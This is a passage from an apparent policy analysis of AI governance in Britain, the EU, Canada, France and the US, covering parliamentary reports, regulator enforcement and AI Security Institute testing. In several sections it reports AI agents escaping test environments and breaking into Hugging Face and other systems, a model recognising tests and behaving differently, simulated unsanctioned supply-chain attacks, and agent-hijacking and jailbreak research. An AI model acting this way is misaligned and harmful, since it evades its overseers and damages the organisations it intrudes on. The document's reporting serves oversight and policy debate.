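The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, replied for the government in April 2024. Her covering letter to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Response* (2024) said that the government had already empowered existing regulators to deal with AI risks. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote back within weeks, still asking for the competition objective, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*. She also called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large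 Language Model report*.

A new government then moved in the direction the committee had wanted on economic opportunity. In January 2025 it promised to multiply publicly owned computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). But the prime minister had commissioned the plan behind this promise from the investor Matt Clifford within days of taking office, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, and nothing in the plan suggests that the Lords report was the reason. By June 2026 there was also a sovereign AI fund, which was related to the committee's idea that Britain might build its own language model. The government did not introduce the mandatory tests, and in September 2026 developers still dealt with AISI voluntarily, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed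 to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

Taken literally, the committee's forecast has held so far. Britain has had no AI disaster on the scale the committee described, and the three-year forecast period ends in February 2027. The committee was also right that cyber attacks would be among the first serious dangers. In spring 2026 the developer Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of what the model could do in cyber operations.

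The complaint about misplaced attention has aged much worse. By November 2026 the Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee could report that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Models acting outside their developers' control were not among the immediate risks that the Lords had listed in 2024. And AISI, the main product of the official interest in high-stakes safety, was the only non-American government body with access to Mythos for testing, as Lord Tarassenko told peers in June. Ministers who had taken the "rebalance" to mean a smaller institute would have had much less to go on. (The committee did not ask for that, but a minister looking for savings could have read it so.)

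The warning about capture is harder to assess. Britain has passed no law on frontier models, so there have been no safety rules for large companies to shape to the disadvantage of small ones. The worry about officials relying on company goodwill looks better founded, since developers still decide whether AISI sees a model before release, but this dependence is far from proof of capture.

So ministers pursued the half of the report that events have undercut, and did not take up the mandatory tests that the other half called for. Even good expert advice can have this result when the people receiving it choose which parts to use.

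The same committee returned to copyright after the votes of 2025. Its members again objected to the lack of transparency about training data, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report*.

### The human rights inquiry of 2025–26

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers, went much further than the Lords had in 2024. Over 14 months it heard from Google, Microsoft, Meta, academics, campaigners and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Regulators told it in February that closer cooperation and more money mattered as much as new powers. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

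The committee's main finding was that British law mostly applies when an AI system is used, so responsibility falls on the employer or police force that bought the system and hardly at all on the company that built it. Large developers can also pass liability on to their customers by contract. A worker whom software wrongly flags for disciplinary action may be unable to challenge the decision because they never learn that software was involved. Members gave other examples, including tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

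*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) sets out their 20 recommendations. They called for a dedicated AI Bill that would sort systems by risk, require prior approval for the riskiest, and place duties on every company in the supply chain. A single independent regulator would oversee these rules and have the power to penalise firms. Having a person present in an automated decision would no longer be enough to count as meaningful human involvement. Parliament would also ban some practices, including software that infers people's emotions.

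The ban would also cover very powerful systems, including artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm, such as by escaping effective human control. Two and a half years earlier, a committee of the same Parliament had warned that fears for human survival must not distract policymakers. The 2026 committee based its proposal on human rights law, and did not say how an official would establish, before anyone builds a system, that it could evade control. It left the list of banned practices to a public consultation, though a bill would have to settle that list in its first few clauses.

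The government had until 14 November to reply, but it had not published a reply when a group of rights organisations complained to the prime minister in a letter, reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The delay proves little on its own, since ministers took more than ten weeks to reply to the 2018 report. The closest thing to an answer came nine days after the report was published, when Narayan (2026) told a different committee by letter that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which commits him to nothing. The government had promised a law on the most powerful models in July 2024, and the committee was largely asking it to keep that promise.

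### How much time the Lords give to AI

Committee reports matter more when the House of Lords keeps returning to them, but in 2026 it had no committee devoted to AI. Lord Pitkeathley, a Labour peer, pointed this out in January when he asked how members might work together without one (Hansard, 2026). Peers did debate AI risks that month, and the minister reported that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026).

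The debate on an AI regulation bill on 4 June 2026 lasted an hour and could not end in a vote. Holmes had eight minutes to open it, and sixteen more peers spoke before the minister, most for about two minutes each (Hansard, 2026). Some of their ideas deserved a longer debate. Tarassenko wanted to make AISI an independent statutory body, so that a future government could not close it overnight, but his bill had not come up in the ballot for private members' time. Baroness Harding complained that the subject needed more than "a series of two-minute soundbites" and proposed a commission like the one under Mary Warnock that examined human embryology in the 1980s.

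Mistakes also go uncorrected when speeches are short. Baroness Alexander wrongly told the House that the United States had made it mandatory to test high-risk AI before release. A later speaker, Lord Taylor, correctly treated the American scheme as voluntary, but nobody had time to point out the contradiction.

The most useful exchange came with seven minutes left, when Lord Harper asked why the government had dropped its promise to legislate. Baroness Lloyd replied that regulators know their own sectors and that AI is best regulated where people use it. Holmes then asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator. Ten minutes of such questioning every month would probably do more than the set speeches.

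In October, the Labour peer Lord Nagaraju asked whether the House of Lords would try out a regular question time on AI. The answer on 14 October was that the committee overseeing procedure had no plans to do so, because peers could already use topical, urgent and written questions, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But each of these depends on a member deciding to raise AI that week, in competition with other subjects.

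### Canada and France

Canada's Senate is the second chamber most like the Lords. The governor general appoints its members on the prime minister's advice, and they serve until 75. It has more formal power than the Lords, because it can reject almost any bill outright and Canada has no equivalent of the Parliament Acts.

That power was no use on AI. In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, as part of a larger bill on privacy. The bill was still in a committee of the elected House of Commons in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session, and it died before senators had a chance to amend it. British peers could force a dispute over copyright in 2025 because a bill about data happened to be passing through their House at the time.

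Canadian senators had offered advice much earlier, in *Challenge Ahead* (2017). The report, by the Senate's committee on social affairs, science and technology, studied robots, AI and 3D printing in health care, and urged the federal government to convene a national conference on them. A legislative proposal for AI took almost five more years and came from ministers rather than senators.

France's indirectly elected Senate went beyond advice and wrote its own bill. In July 2025, three members of its culture committee, Laure Darcos, Agnès Evren and Pierre Ouzoulias, reported on AI and creative work. They wanted developers and copyright owners to negotiate first, and Parliament to legislate if the talks failed. The bill, which senators put forward that December, took a different approach from the disclosure rules British peers had fought for.

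The French bill would shift the burden of proof. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books ordinarily has to prove it, using records that only the company holds. Under the bill she would need only an indication that made the use plausible, such as output that closely resembles her text. The court would then presume that the company had used her books unless the company proved otherwise. Ministers would not have to write regulations, and the company would have a reason to produce its records.

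The drawback is that a company may struggle to prove that one book was absent from billions of pages, especially if it kept poor records or bought the data from someone else. Small developers would struggle most. Courts would also have to decide how strong an indication must be, and a model can produce text resembling a famous novel because it learned from reviews of the book.

The Senate took up the bill, but the directly elected National Assembly has to pass it too. If the two chambers cannot agree on a text, the government may let the Assembly decide.

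## The power to compel: what regulators have done about AI

Apart from the courts, regulators are the only unelected bodies in Britain that can order an AI company to do something. They can demand records, require changes to a product, impose fines and, in some cases, take a product off the market. Regulators elsewhere have similar powers, and an Italian regulator used them against ChatGPT four months after its launch.

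### Old laws and a new technology

Most of these powers come from laws written for other purposes, with the EU's AI Act the main exception. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies when a developer trains a model on information about identifiable people. The UK kept its own version after Brexit.

| Law | Who enforces it | When it reaches AI | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
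| GDPR and UK GDPR | National data-protection authorities, such as the UK's Information Commissioner | The AI involves personal data | 4% of worldwide turnover, or €20m (£17.5m in the UK) if higher |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Ofcom | A service carries illegal material or content harmful to children | 10% of worldwide revenue, or £18m if higher |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | European Commission, for the largest platforms | A platform fails to control risks, including those of AI tools built into it | 6% of worldwide turnover |
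| Consumer law (UK) | Competition and Markets Authority | A firm misleads customers or treats them unfairly | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (US) | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A firm deceives customers or treats them unfairly | Usually none for a first offence |
| AI Act (EU) | European Commission, for general-purpose models | The developer breaks rules written for AI | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15m if higher |

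Competition law has done less so far. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority spent more than a year reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, then decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, so there was no merger to investigate.

Under the older laws, a regulator can act on a worry about AI only if it involves personal data, misleading claims or illegal images. Many real harms do, but most of the dangers that AISI tests for don't. For example, a model that can break into a power company's network need not reveal anyone's personal data or mislead a customer.

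Five cases give a fair idea of how regulators have used what they have.

| Case | What set it off | Power used | Sanction | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT | Data leak, March 2023 | Emergency ban after 10 days; fine after 19 months | €15m and a publicity campaign | A court annulled the fine in March 2026; changes to the product remained |
| UK and Clearview AI | Press reports about a face database, 2020 | Fine and deletion order, May 2022 | £7.5m | One tribunal overturned it; a higher one revived the case in October 2025 |
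| Ireland and X | Use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, 2024 | Urgent court application | None | X gave way in about a month |
| UK, EU and X | Sexualised images made with Grok, January 2026 | Formal investigations | None before X changed the tool | X restricted the editing of photos of real people |
| US and Rytr | A tool that wrote product reviews | Settlement, December 2024 | Ban on selling the tool; no fine | The FTC cancelled its own order a year later |

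### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, banned OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI closed the service in Italy. The Garante conditionally suspended the ban on 11 April. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users keep their data out of training and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

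The formal case took much longer. The Garante notified OpenAI of the charges in January 2024 and decided on the fine that November. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also ordered OpenAI to pay for a six-month public information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

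The Court of Rome needed only one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal to rule that the Garante no longer had the authority to issue its decision. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for its cross-border business. OpenAI had no European base when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act. According to PPC Land, OpenAI incorporated an Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak, and the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised it as OpenAI's European base in February 2024. The Garante continued its case and issued its decision nine months later.

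The Garante argued, reasonably, that the breaches had ended before the Irish company gained recognition, so the new rules on which regulator was in charge could not apply to them. The judge answered that a court would then have to examine the breaches before deciding who was entitled to examine them. She relied on a 2019 opinion by the EU's data-protection authorities, under which a pending case moves with the company until a regulator reaches a final decision. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin.

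So nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. It also advises AI companies to treat the choice of country, and the speed of recognition there, as strategic decisions. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, but its reasoning lets a foreign company under investigation choose its regulator by opening an office in time.

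The ruling weakened regulators' slower powers more than their power to act quickly. National authorities can still take urgent temporary measures against a company based elsewhere in the EU, and the ban that changed ChatGPT was a temporary measure. In 2025 the Garante also blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and that ban was still in force in March 2026.

### Britain and Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sold police forces a tool for searching them. The UK Information Commissioner's Office began a joint investigation with the Australian regulator in July 2020. Nearly two years later, the UK office fined Clearview just over £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. The office had proposed a fine of £17 million under the previous Commissioner.

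By then Clearview had no British customers, and it argued that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators, agreed in October 2023 because Clearview sold only to foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal held that UK data-protection law does not extend to what foreign states do. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025, holding that the exemption protects foreign states but not a private company that sells them a service. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider the rest of Clearview's appeal, more than five years after the investigation opened.

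The ruling still matters because most frontier developers are American, and a British regulator could do little about them if it had no power over how foreign companies use British people's data. But Clearview has no office in Britain, so a fine may be hard to collect even if it survives every appeal.

### Two disputes over Grok

People use Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, mostly through the social network X. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to give up the disputed processing permanently, and the case ended in September. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the first time a lead authority had used these powers over AI. The Irish regulator opened a new inquiry into Grok's training data in April 2025.

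The same regulator had persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause plans to train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed the plans in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and measures to remove identifying details. This is one of the few cases in which a regulator intervened before an AI developer began the training in question. It also led to the first opinion from all the EU's data-protection authorities on how the GDPR applies to training AI models.

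In the second dispute, around the new year of 2026, X users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it often did. Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. The European Commission followed under the Digital Services Act two weeks later, and data-protection regulators in London and Dublin did so in February. In the first half of January, before any regulator had made a finding, X limited the tool to paying subscribers and then announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. Ministers, newspapers and campaigners were pressing X at the same time, so the regulators deserve only part of the credit.

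Ofcom could investigate X because X is a social network, but it said that the Act did not let it investigate the separate Grok app for creating the same images. Ministers later took powers in the Crime and Policing Act to close this kind of gap.

### The United States and Rytr

The FTC polices deceptive business practices. In September 2024 it announced cases against companies that used AI to mislead people or exaggerated what their AI could do. One of the companies, DoNotPay, had advertised a "robot lawyer". It agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

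Rytr sold a writing assistant with an option for generating customer reviews. According to the FTC, the tool invented details users had not supplied, and some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering the review option. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that a writing tool with honest uses is not unlawful just because a customer might lie with it.

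One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became chair a month after the order took effect, and the president removed the two remaining Democratic commissioners that spring. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders that might burden AI innovation, and in December the FTC cancelled the Rytr order. The objection to the original case has some merit, but the company had not asked a court to overturn the order, and the FTC cancelled it because the people in charge had changed.

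### What the European Commission can do under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

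The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and answers. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. It can then require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request faces the same fine as one that breaks the rules. For a company with annual sales of €40 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be €1.2 billion.

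The Commission has more legal power over frontier developers than any other body in this comparison. It can fine a company that refuses access to its models, while AISI can examine models only when companies agree.

The first test came quickly, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems during the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's gained access to three organisations. The Commission judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on reporting by Euronews. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said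 that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Officials could also point out that the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But the drafters had planned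 trials in mind, so it is far from obvious that the phrase describes a test that reached the real world by accident.

If the exclusion covers the summer's incidents, the Commission's powers begin only when a model is released, and any developer can run a dangerous model internally without answering to anyone under these rules. The Commons' business committee identified the same gap in Britain.

### Why the Commission is not an independent regulator

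The Commission enforces the AI Act through its AI Office, which is part of its own staff. The commissioners are politicians whom national governments nominate and the European Parliament approves as a group. Besides overseeing enforcement, the commissioners propose EU laws, negotiate trade deals and promote European industry. Virkkunen, the commissioner who answers for the AI Office's work, also has Europe's "technological sovereignty" in her brief, so she is responsible for penalising American AI companies and for helping European ones compete with them.

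The European Commission both enforces the EU's rules on technology companies and negotiates its trade deals. Legislators usually set up independent regulators to keep such jobs apart. Combining them creates suspicion that enforcement is too harsh or too lenient. American officials have often complained that EU penalties on technology companies are protectionism, while a European consumer might wonder whether the Commission would treat a company leniently during tariff talks. The EU's courts can cancel or reduce an unfair fine, but this doesn't help when the Commission chooses not to impose one.

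The Act gives outsiders one role, on a scientific panel of up to 60 experts that advises the AI Office. The Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the "systemic risk" category, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that names the developer and gives their reasons. The Commission may then use its full powers to investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company.

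In both cases the Commission "may" act but does not have to. The panel can therefore only advise, but it has a formal route to a body that can compel. AISI has no such route, but its staff test models themselves. The panel's members are mostly researchers with other jobs, and much of what they know about a model will come from its developer's publications or from the Commission.

### The British clause of October 2026

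Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but in October 2026 ministers tried to add a small part of such a law to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates 2018 rules that require operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, health care and drinking water, to protect their systems and report serious incidents. According to a minister's explanation reproduced in Westminster Brief, it would also cover, among others, large data centres, firms that provide remote IT support, and companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances.

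AI came into the bill late. In August Baroness Kidron, who had led the copyright revolt, tabled an amendment to find out whether one of the bill's definitions covered chatbots and large language models, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It was a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain something. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said the government was considering how to protect essential services from AI cyber attacks and from "loss of control", meaning AI systems evading human oversight. He mentioned near-miss reporting and proper reviews of AI incidents. The government tabled its clause a week later.

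Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the move's purpose as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would come later. Smith (2026), a critic, describes a much wider reach in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. A model's developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used the model.

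These accounts are compatible. The aim may be to investigate incidents in essential services, but a proper investigation requires access to the model, whose developer is probably in California. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would not cover AI in general. It would exclude a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous advice, and probably also a model that nobody had yet connected to an essential service.

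Parliament would be giving ministers the power to investigate AI developers, presumably with help from AISI's staff. The Information Commissioner and Ofcom make such decisions without asking a minister. Some people will prefer ministers to decide, since ministers answer to Parliament. But ministers also have reasons to stay friendly with the companies, whose goodwill AISI still needs to see new models early.

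Smith's complaint about scrutiny is largely fair. MPs finished their main work on the bill on 16 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and the Lords committees on the constitution and on delegated powers reported on it in July. Both committees check for broad ministerial powers, but their reports could not cover a clause that ministers wrote in October. MPs did consider the Lords' changes on 24 November, but the bill was not yet law, and peers were due to take it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

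Smith also warns that the clause could slow British access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no AI law at the time, so something else must explain most of the 7%, and the AI Act can account for only a few points of the EU's figure.

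Reporting duties may matter more in practice than inspections. Under the bill, an operator that suffers a serious incident must send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. This applies even if attackers have got in but nothing has stopped working yet. But operators can only report incidents they have noticed. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks says that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. She wants firms to monitor their agents as they run so that reports arrive in time to be useful.

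The government's clause does not include a power to shut systems down. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed an amendment that would have allowed regulations under the bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an emergency. The campaign group ControlAI published the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Narayan chose persuasion instead. In a speech on 12 October he told developers, whom no British law obliges to comply, that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

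### How often, how late and against whom

Regulators have changed what AI developers do more often than one would guess from the fines they have issued. OpenAI, Meta and X altered products or plans under pressure from regulators, and DeepSeek lost access to Italy. However, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante's fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period when generative AI reached the public. The Forum also reports that an official from another country announced that a decision on OpenAI was ready, but the decision never appeared.

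Fines are rare in this field. PPC Land reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in one. In 2025 Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases and imposed two fines, together worth €47,000. Ireland has imposed billions in fines, but appeals take years. The campaign group noyb said in September 2025 that the Irish regulator had collected only 0.6% of its fines against big companies, with most of the rest under appeal. Noyb often litigates against that regulator, so its figure deserves some caution.

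Losing in court does not always mean that the regulator was wrong about the facts. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly weighed fault and proportionality, though the court largely accepted that Amazon had broken the rules. Courts are right to insist on procedure, but as a result a company with good lawyers can expect to keep its money for a long time, perhaps forever.

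How quickly a regulator can act depends mostly on which power it uses. Emergency bans and court applications took days or weeks. Fines took one and a half to two years to impose and several more to defend in court. By the time the Rome court ruled on the 2023 version of ChatGPT, OpenAI had replaced the models behind it several times. Only the faster powers would help against a dangerous frontier model, and a regulator can use them only when it already knows what to look for. The Garante knew about the leak because users could see it on their own screens. An agent that copies files from a company's servers may leave nothing for a regulator to see.

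Almost all of this enforcement has been against companies. One exception came in December 2021, when the Dutch data-protection authority fined the national tax administration €2.75 million for how it had used people's nationality, including in an algorithm that selected childcare-benefit claims for checking. The authority's investigation had helped establish the facts of the scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, but by the time it issued the fine, a parliamentary inquiry had reported and the cabinet had resigned.

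Regulators have no power over governments' larger decisions about AI, such as how much to spend on it, whether to sign a partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, or when to introduce a promised law. The AI Act does not apply to systems that states use solely for military, defence or national-security purposes.

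## Expertise: what AI safety institutes know and how they find it out

A regulator can order an AI company to hand over its records, but few employ anyone who could tell from those records whether a new model can break into a power company's network. Governments set up AI safety institutes to answer such questions by experiment. Britain's AISI has relied on the consent of the companies that built the models for everything it has learned about them before release.

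### From access to publication

AISI starts its work on a new model by asking the developer for access. The developer normally keeps the model on its own computers and gives the institute's researchers a private connection to it, ideally before release. Researchers can test open models without permission because anyone can download them.

Testers at the institutes then try to find out the most the model can do, which takes more freedom than a paying customer gets. In cyber tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), they turn off some of the model's safety filters and let it use the open internet. With the filters on, the model might refuse a task it could do, hiding a dangerous skill that a criminal could still use by getting round the filters.

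A cyber task might put the model inside a copy of a small firm's network and ask it to retrieve one protected file. Researchers grade such tasks by the experience a human would need. They run each task many times, because a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. Repetition is expensive, so the AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop, which reruns a test only until the estimate is precise enough. The institute's main testing software, Inspect, is also free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the United States, so one institute can rerun another's test if both have access to the model.

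In other tests, researchers attack a model's safeguards. They look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that make the model ignore its safety rules, and record how long the search takes.

The developer needs the exact attack from a test in order to block it, and a minister needs to know what the model could do if someone misused it. The public gets less detail, partly because a published jailbreak would help people misuse the model. AISI published its first analysis of trends in its results in December 2025, two years after testing began, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the results as aggregated. Readers could see how fast models were improving, but often not which company's model had produced which result. AISI has published separate findings on some models by name.

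AISI can do this because it has the staff. The government calls its testing team the largest of any state-backed AI body. In November the Budget set aside £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) does not give AISI's share. AISI's leadership has been less settled. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then director, wrote that he had joined only a few months earlier. By the following September, Henry de Zoete was director.

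### What the tests have found

By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 frontier models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half by the time of the report. *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (MLex, 2025) reports that models now far surpass PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology. Every model AISI tested was still vulnerable to jailbreaks.

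The institute also measures the longest cyber task a model can finish without help, judged by how long the task would take a person. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 was doubling in under five. If a model can manage a one-hour task today, an eight-month doubling time implies that models will manage a task of just under three hours in a year, and a five-month doubling time implies one of more than five hours. Models released since February have improved faster still. A minister deciding how quickly hospitals must replace old software can use such a figure, though the trend may not continue.

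The evidence about weaknesses found and fixed is much thinner. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, citing the annual report of the department that ran it. The government's press notice, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), says that AISI was already helping companies identify and fix such problems. Neither source lets outsiders see how serious the flaws were or how many the companies fixed.

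The best-documented fix followed work by the American institute, CAISI. In a September 2025 post on its work with CAISI and AISI, OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other defences stood in the way. CAISI's researchers combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is also the company's own account, but it is specific, and a company has little to gain by exaggerating how easily outsiders broke into its product.

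Releases that a company postponed or cancelled because of an institute's test are harder to find. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, but that was the company's own decision. Institutes may have caused delays that nobody has made public. On the public evidence, though, their tests lead to repairs, and developers still decide when to release their models.

### When the model knows it is a test

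A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. AISI's researchers tried to disguise their tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but in 85% of runs the model still suspected it was being tested. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, so the rate of bad behaviour in a test is best treated as a minimum for the rate elsewhere.

Bad results are therefore more informative than good ones. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people install, so the damage spreads to all of them. The model might behave differently in a real company, but OpenAI can still see from the comparison with older models that something has changed for the worse.

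Testing can itself be dangerous. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from the institute's research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. Some of the agents being tested had taken what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The agents had open internet access and fewer filters, conditions that make the tests informative but also made these actions possible.

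AISI's own staff caught the problem, and the institute published a full technical report. On 1 October it described changes to its security and the work that remained. By contrast, OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face that same month only when Hugging Face told it. Still, AISI asks companies to contain their models and had failed to do so itself, so a developer deciding how much access to grant it would be right to ask what has changed.

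### CAISI and the officials around it

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their models before and after release. It has also tested open models from China. In 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. The commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The finding may be sound, but the US government has an interest in publishing it because it wants American companies to win.

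In 2026 the important American decisions moved to security officials, beginning with the National Security Agency's say over which models the executive order covers. CAISI can contribute measurements and advice but has no vote. When the White House intervened in September over who should see new models first, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

### Access by consent, 2023 to 2026

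At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Six months later the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard that some had not done so. Accounts of its report differ on how certain this was. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, states as fact that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models, and the committee's press release, carried by Wired-GOV, refers to developers that had refused access. In the passage of the report that Computer Weekly quotes, MPs are more cautious, saying they were "concerned" by suggestions of this and considering what it would mean "if true".

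They asked the government to name any company that had refused and to give the company's reasons. They also asked which models the institute had tested, what it had found, and whether developers had changed anything as a result. Those are still the right questions, and the government has since answered only the easier half, by giving the total number of models tested and a rough count of the flaws found.

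In autumn 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the promised law on the most powerful models would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding. No bill appeared, and the plan lapsed in 2026. So when access failed again that September, AISI had no more legal power than it had in 2023.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

AISI had tested Mythos Preview in the spring, but early in September Anthropic released its successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, without giving the institute access. On 9 September, Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with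 the US government to widen access.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and gave a second reason: "Because they're American companies".

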